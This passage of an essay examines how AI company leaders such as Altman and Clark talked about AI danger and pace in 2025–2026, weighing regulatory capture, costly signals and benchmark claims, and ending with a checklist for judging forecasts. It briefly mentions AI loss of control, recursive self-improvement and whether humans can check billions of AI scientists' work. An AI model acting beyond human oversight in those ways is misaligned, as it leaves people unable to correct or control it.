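| Pleasing the audience | Tone follows the listeners' mood | Most Americans welcomed a slowdown, but the president called the danger a hoax |
| Sincere concern | Tone follows new evidence, and companies accept real costs | Tone hardened after the July attack, and the companies accepted some costs |

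The wish to avoid rules explains Altman's public statements in 2025 better than those in 2026. By 2025, he was calling it "disastrous" to require government approval before a model's release. Zvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was mainly representing his business and fitting in with the mood. But Altman sounded more alarmed as the bills multiplied in 2026, when he should have sounded calmer if avoiding rules were still his main aim.

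Capture is harder to rule out. A company that wants to handicap its rivals would ask for limits on everyone, but a company that sincerely fears a race would do the same, because slowing down alone might only let a less careful competitor take the lead. The companies' own slowdowns don't settle the question either, since the motive may be commercial rather than concern for the public. Sacks also argued that slowing down was good business after the Hugging Face attack, because customers want predictable models and a damaging cyberattack could bring enormous lawsuits.

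A better test of the capture theory would be a rule that costs the leading companies a lot and their smaller rivals little, and liability for the damage that agents cause is a good candidate. Constantin (2026) noted in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe's strict product liability rules start on 9 December. The theory will look weaker if the companies accept similar rules in the United States, and stronger if they support audits but lobby against liability.

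None of this can establish how dangerous AI is. A company's selfish motive for warning about a danger is a reason to ignore the warning, but it isn't evidence that the danger is unreal. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a danger is real, and a 90% chance that the company would warn about it whether it was real or not. Their estimate should stay at 30% after the warning, because the warning was equally likely either way.

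A warning is more informative when it costs the company money. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the company would give up the same amount of revenue if the danger were real, and a 20% chance if it were not. If the company does give up the revenue, the person should raise their estimate from 30% to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.14), or about 56%. The same reasoning applies to reassurance. When a company that profits from calm reassures the public, listeners should look for evidence that the company does not control.

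### A warning that is also a sales pitch

Clark's IMF lecture on 17 October 2026 is a useful test case because he tried to convey both benefits and dangers to people with the power to act. He said the singularity had begun, meaning a period when AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep pace. He expected big changes within "a handful of years".

Clark supported the claim with figures that listeners could check. When Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general test, was launched in January 2025, the best AI systems scored 8%, and by October 2026 the best score was 67.7%. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2% in November 2024 to 94%. These are large gains, but he gave only the first and last scores. Listeners could not tell whether AI had improved steadily or in one leap, which matters if they want to know how much warning they will have before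 the next gain.

His most striking evidence came from TheoPhysEval, a test of 50 unpublished physics problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties. When the physicists examined its apparent mistakes, they repeatedly found errors that experts had missed in their own official answers, and the final score was 49 out of 50. But if the physicists rechecked only the official answers that differed from the model's, they would have missed any error that appeared in both.

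Clark forecast, based on Anthropic's modelling, that American output would reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI could do a broad range of tasks on its own and spread quickly. Output was a little over $30 trillion in 2025, so this implies growth of roughly 7% or 8% a year. He didn't say whether the figure included inflation. If it did, the forecast is less dramatic than it sounds, because recent growth, also including inflation, has been about 5%.

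He admitted that he didn't know which experiments people should leave to AI, or how much of AI's science they needed to understand. But the published text of the lecture leaves out a relevant forecast of his own and gives no date for full recursive self-improvement. In the previous issue of his newsletter, he had written that it was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, his earlier estimate.

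Clark's lecture is also much more hopeful than his remarks to an IMF panel the day before. When the IMF's managing director compared AI to a Formula 1 car that might leave the track, Clark replied that it was worse, like racing "at night without maybe brakes", according to Boston 25 News' *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (2026). He also said his children's toys were more heavily regulated than the superintelligence he worked on. In the lecture, he said he would focus on the benefits, though he still warned of biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

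This affected the actions he offered his audience. To share in the benefits, they could build laboratories and power stations and speed up the path from discovery to clinic. To address the dangers, he called for strict oversight, rules and restraint but described no specific rule. The research on fear appeals suggests that officials were more likely to act on his proposals for sharing in the benefits.

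One of Clark's figures shows why the second part needed more detail. He imagined the world's 10 million scientists directing a billion AI scientists, or even ten billion. With a billion, each person would supervise 100 and have 24 minutes in a 40-hour week to check each AI's work. Ten billion would reduce that to 2.4 minutes.

Clark told the audience that he had co-founded Anthropic, and in his introduction to the published text he described himself as both a narrator of AI progress and one of the people causing it. However, he did not point out that the data centres and automated laboratories he recommended would also increase demand for products like Anthropic's. His advice could still be right, but listeners needed that fact to judge it.

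A company could describe continuous progress and its stakes together in a few sentences, without sounding gentler or more frightening than the evidence. It might write: "Since 2024, the length of the software tasks that AI can do has doubled about every three months. Another year at that rate would multiply it by about 17, though the trend could change. Most workplaces will adapt much more slowly, but criminals and AI laboratories can use a better model immediately. We sell these models, so please check our figures against independent ones."

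### A checklist for statements about pace

These questions apply equally to reassurance and alarm:

1. What is changing gradually or quickly: AI's abilities, its use in the economy, the release of models, or daily life?
2. What is the rate, over what period, and where would it lead if it continued?
3. Is a date the most likely year, the point at which the chance reaches 50%, or just a possibility? Does it assume that nobody slows AI down?
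4. Can outsiders check the evidence, and has the speaker published earlier forecasts that turned out wrong?
5. If something went wrong, what did the AI do, and which decisions by people allowed it?
6. What can this audience do, and would it still be worth doing if the forecast were wrong?
7. What does the speaker stand to gain, and what have they already given up?
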